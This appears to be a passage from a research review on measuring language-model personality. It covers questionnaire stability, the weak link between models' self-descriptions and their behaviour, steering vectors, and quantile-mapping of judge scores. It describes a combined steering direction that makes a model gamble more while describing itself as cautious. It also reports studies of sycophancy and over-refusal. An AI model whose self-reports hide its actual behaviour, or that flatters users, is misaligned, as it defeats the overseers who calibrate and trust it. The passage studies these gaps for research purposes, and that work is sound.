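Scores can also be fairly stable when the questions are reordered. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) gave models a persona and repeated a questionnaire five times in different orders. All five results were identical for 61% of the 9,000 scores, and the average gap between the highest and the lowest was 0.22 points. The largest gap was 2.67, so a single run can still be badly wrong, and the study uses the median of the five. The effect of order also depends on the model. In *CAPE* (2025), it changed the profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B but not those of two GPT models. Researchers can avoid order effects by asking each question in a new conversation.

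### What models say and what they do

Even a stable, well-balanced questionnaire might measure only how a model describes itself. Contreras tested this with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five reliable scales, all with alphas of at least 0.93, but the average correlation between scale scores and human ratings of the models' answers to ordinary requests was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity (0.40) and negative for guardedness (−0.14), even though the raters saw clear differences in how cautious the models were.

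For responsiveness, which is roughly how helpful and engaged a model is, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against a judge model would have accepted it. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) and could be due to chance, but it is a reason to include human ratings in the comparison.

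*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chat models with their behavior in tasks adapted from psychology, which measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from studies of people, compared with 50% for guessing. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of its associations went in the expected direction.

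The researchers also told the models to be agreeable. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion, and they recorded whether it changed its answer. They tested how well each measure predicted whether a model had been given the agreeable persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that it had by about 52 (a regression coefficient of 3.95), while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only 1.03 (a coefficient of 0.03).

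The questionnaire is not a good measure of sycophancy, because the prompt changed the score enormously but hardly changed the behavior. The claim that the models are inconsistent is weaker, because an agreeable model doesn't have to be sycophantic, and links found in people may not apply to language models.

### The same push on questionnaires and games

A questionnaire and a game use different prompts, which might explain why their results differ. Kocielnik and colleagues reduced this problem by steering with the same direction at the same strength in both. They compared nine extraction methods in four models, using the card and balloon games, a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on risky activities. To make strengths comparable, they scaled each steering vector by how much activations normally vary along its direction.

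The table shows the median effects, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted only effects above 3.5.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the game | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (risk) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
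| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

As the section on extraction explained, directions from descriptions of a person changed only what the models said, and most of the game instructions' effect on choices came from wording about quantities. The average effect of the directions from descriptions on choices stayed negligible even when steering strength was raised from 0.5 to 8.

The directions that changed choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-descriptions. After the researchers removed everything a direction shared with the other group, it kept 92% to 102% of its effect on average. A direction from the model's own choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game, so it is hard to call it a general risk-taking direction.

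Because the two kinds of direction are so separate, one can combine them. Let *B* be a direction that changes behavior and *S* one that changes self-description, both of length 1. The combined direction is

(1 − *β*)*B* + *sβS*

scaled to length 1, where *β* sets the share of *S* and *s* is 1 or −1. In a toy example with *B* = (1, 0), *S* = (0, 1) and *β* = 0.5, the result is (0.71, 0.71) for *s* = 1. Steering along it makes the model take more risks and describe itself as more risk-taking. For *s* = −1 it is (0.71, −0.71), and the model takes more risks while describing itself as more cautious.

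The real models behaved much like this. With *s* = 1, choices and self-descriptions moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. With *s* = −1, they moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Setting *s* = 1 restores agreement only in a limited sense, because the 91% figure doesn't account for the size of the changes and the agreement comes from two separate pushes rather than one underlying trait. The result for *s* = −1 is more worrying for calibration, because a researcher who used only the questionnaire could calibrate a model to a low risk score while making it gamble more.

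These experiments test one trait, on single decisions, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy may be different, since it is largely about what a model says to the user. But a calibrated "caution" setting for a model that spends money or runs code should be tested on those actions.

### Sounding forgiving

*Persona Vectors in Games* by Sun and Zhang compares judge ratings, projections and choices in the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. When prompts encouraged altruism, the judge's ratings and the projections onto the altruism direction rose together. Prompts that encouraged selfishness left both close to their values with no prompt, so the model may already have been selfish by default, or selfishness may lie along a different direction.

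Sun and Zhang then steered the model. Its choices are a better check here than its projections, which are of little use because steering raises them at the steered layer by construction. In the Dictator Game, where the model decides how much of $100 to give away, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 at a strength of 3. Negative steering worked less well, and below a strength of −2 the model became more generous again in some games.

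In another game, the model had cost someone $100 and could pay them compensation. As the steering strength rose from 0 to 5, its altruism rating tripled while the payment rose by only 50%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the judge's ratings aren't on a ratio scale, so a tripled rating needn't mean three times the altruism. A strength of 5 is also in the range where the text becomes less coherent.

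The results for forgiveness are harder to explain away, because even the judge's ranking of the answers is wrong. In one game, the model decided how much money to entrust to a player who had betrayed it before. As the steering strength rose, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. At high strengths, the model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and sent a cautious $30 or so. With less steering, it was more likely to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and mention the potential gain from investing. If this judge had been used to calibrate forgiveness, higher settings on the scale would have led the model to entrust less money.

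GPT-4.1-mini both rated the answers and extracted the dollar amounts from them, which Sun and Zhang note could introduce shared biases. But extracting an amount takes little judgment, so the amounts are probably more reliable than the ratings.

### Matching judge scores to people

ActTraitBench measures behavior with 11 short scenarios, each meant to capture one facet of a Big Five trait, such as anxiety or trust. The model responds with a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to share, followed by an explanation of about 50 words. A judge uses both to give a trait score from 1 to 5.

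Judges often use a scale unevenly, for example by avoiding the ends. Yang and colleagues correct this with quantile mapping, which replaces a judge score with the human score at the same rank. They take the human scores from a standard Big Five questionnaire. For each facet, the method has three steps:

1. Find which percentiles the judge's score covers among all the judge's scores.
2. Find the human scores in the same range of percentiles.
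3. Replace the judge's score with their average.

Suppose the judge gave ten answers the scores 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, while the human scores are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The judge's 3s are in positions two to five. The human scores in those positions are 2, 2, 3 and 3, so every 3 becomes 2.5:

| Judge's score | Positions | Human scores there | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
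| 3 | 2–5 | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 6–9 | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The average falls from 3.5 to 3.2, the same as the human average, and the scores now spread over the whole scale. This corrects for a judge that scores too high, too low or too close to the middle. It would also correct the hypothetical judge that squares its scores, as long as both sets of scores came from comparable answers.

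The mapping uses only the ranks of the judge's scores, so its output would match the human distribution even if the judge measured the wrong thing. If we replaced the judge's scores with the number of words in each explanation, the shortest explanation would get the lowest human score and the longest would get the highest. The resulting "anxiety" scores would have a human distribution but measure length. The mapping therefore doesn't test whether the answer with the highest judge score comes from the most anxious respondent.

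Other evidence is needed to show that the scenarios measure the right traits. Yang and colleagues had 47 or 94 people answer each scenario and the personality questionnaire. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. Since mapping preserves the order of the scores, it can't improve these correlations much. The correlations may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers rewrote and retested scenarios that showed no significant correlation and haven't yet confirmed the final set with new participants. The participants all answered in Chinese, and a scenario linked to a trait in people may not be linked to it in a language model.

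The choice of comparison group matters too. If a group of models really were more agreeable than people, mapping their scores onto the human distribution would erase the difference.

Yang and colleagues use the mapped scores to compare 14 models' decisions with their self-descriptions. The average squared difference across the five traits was 0.445 for people and as high as 2.170 for one model. More than half of GLM-5's gap of 1.789 came from neuroticism, where its self-description scored 1.08 and its decisions scored 3.39. With persona prompts, 12 of the 14 models matched the requested trait level more closely in their self-descriptions than in their decisions.

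Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had the smallest gap, 0.189, and its scores were mostly near 3 on both measures. A model whose answers and decisions all scored 3 would have a gap of 0, so researchers should first check that both scores move when they steer the trait.
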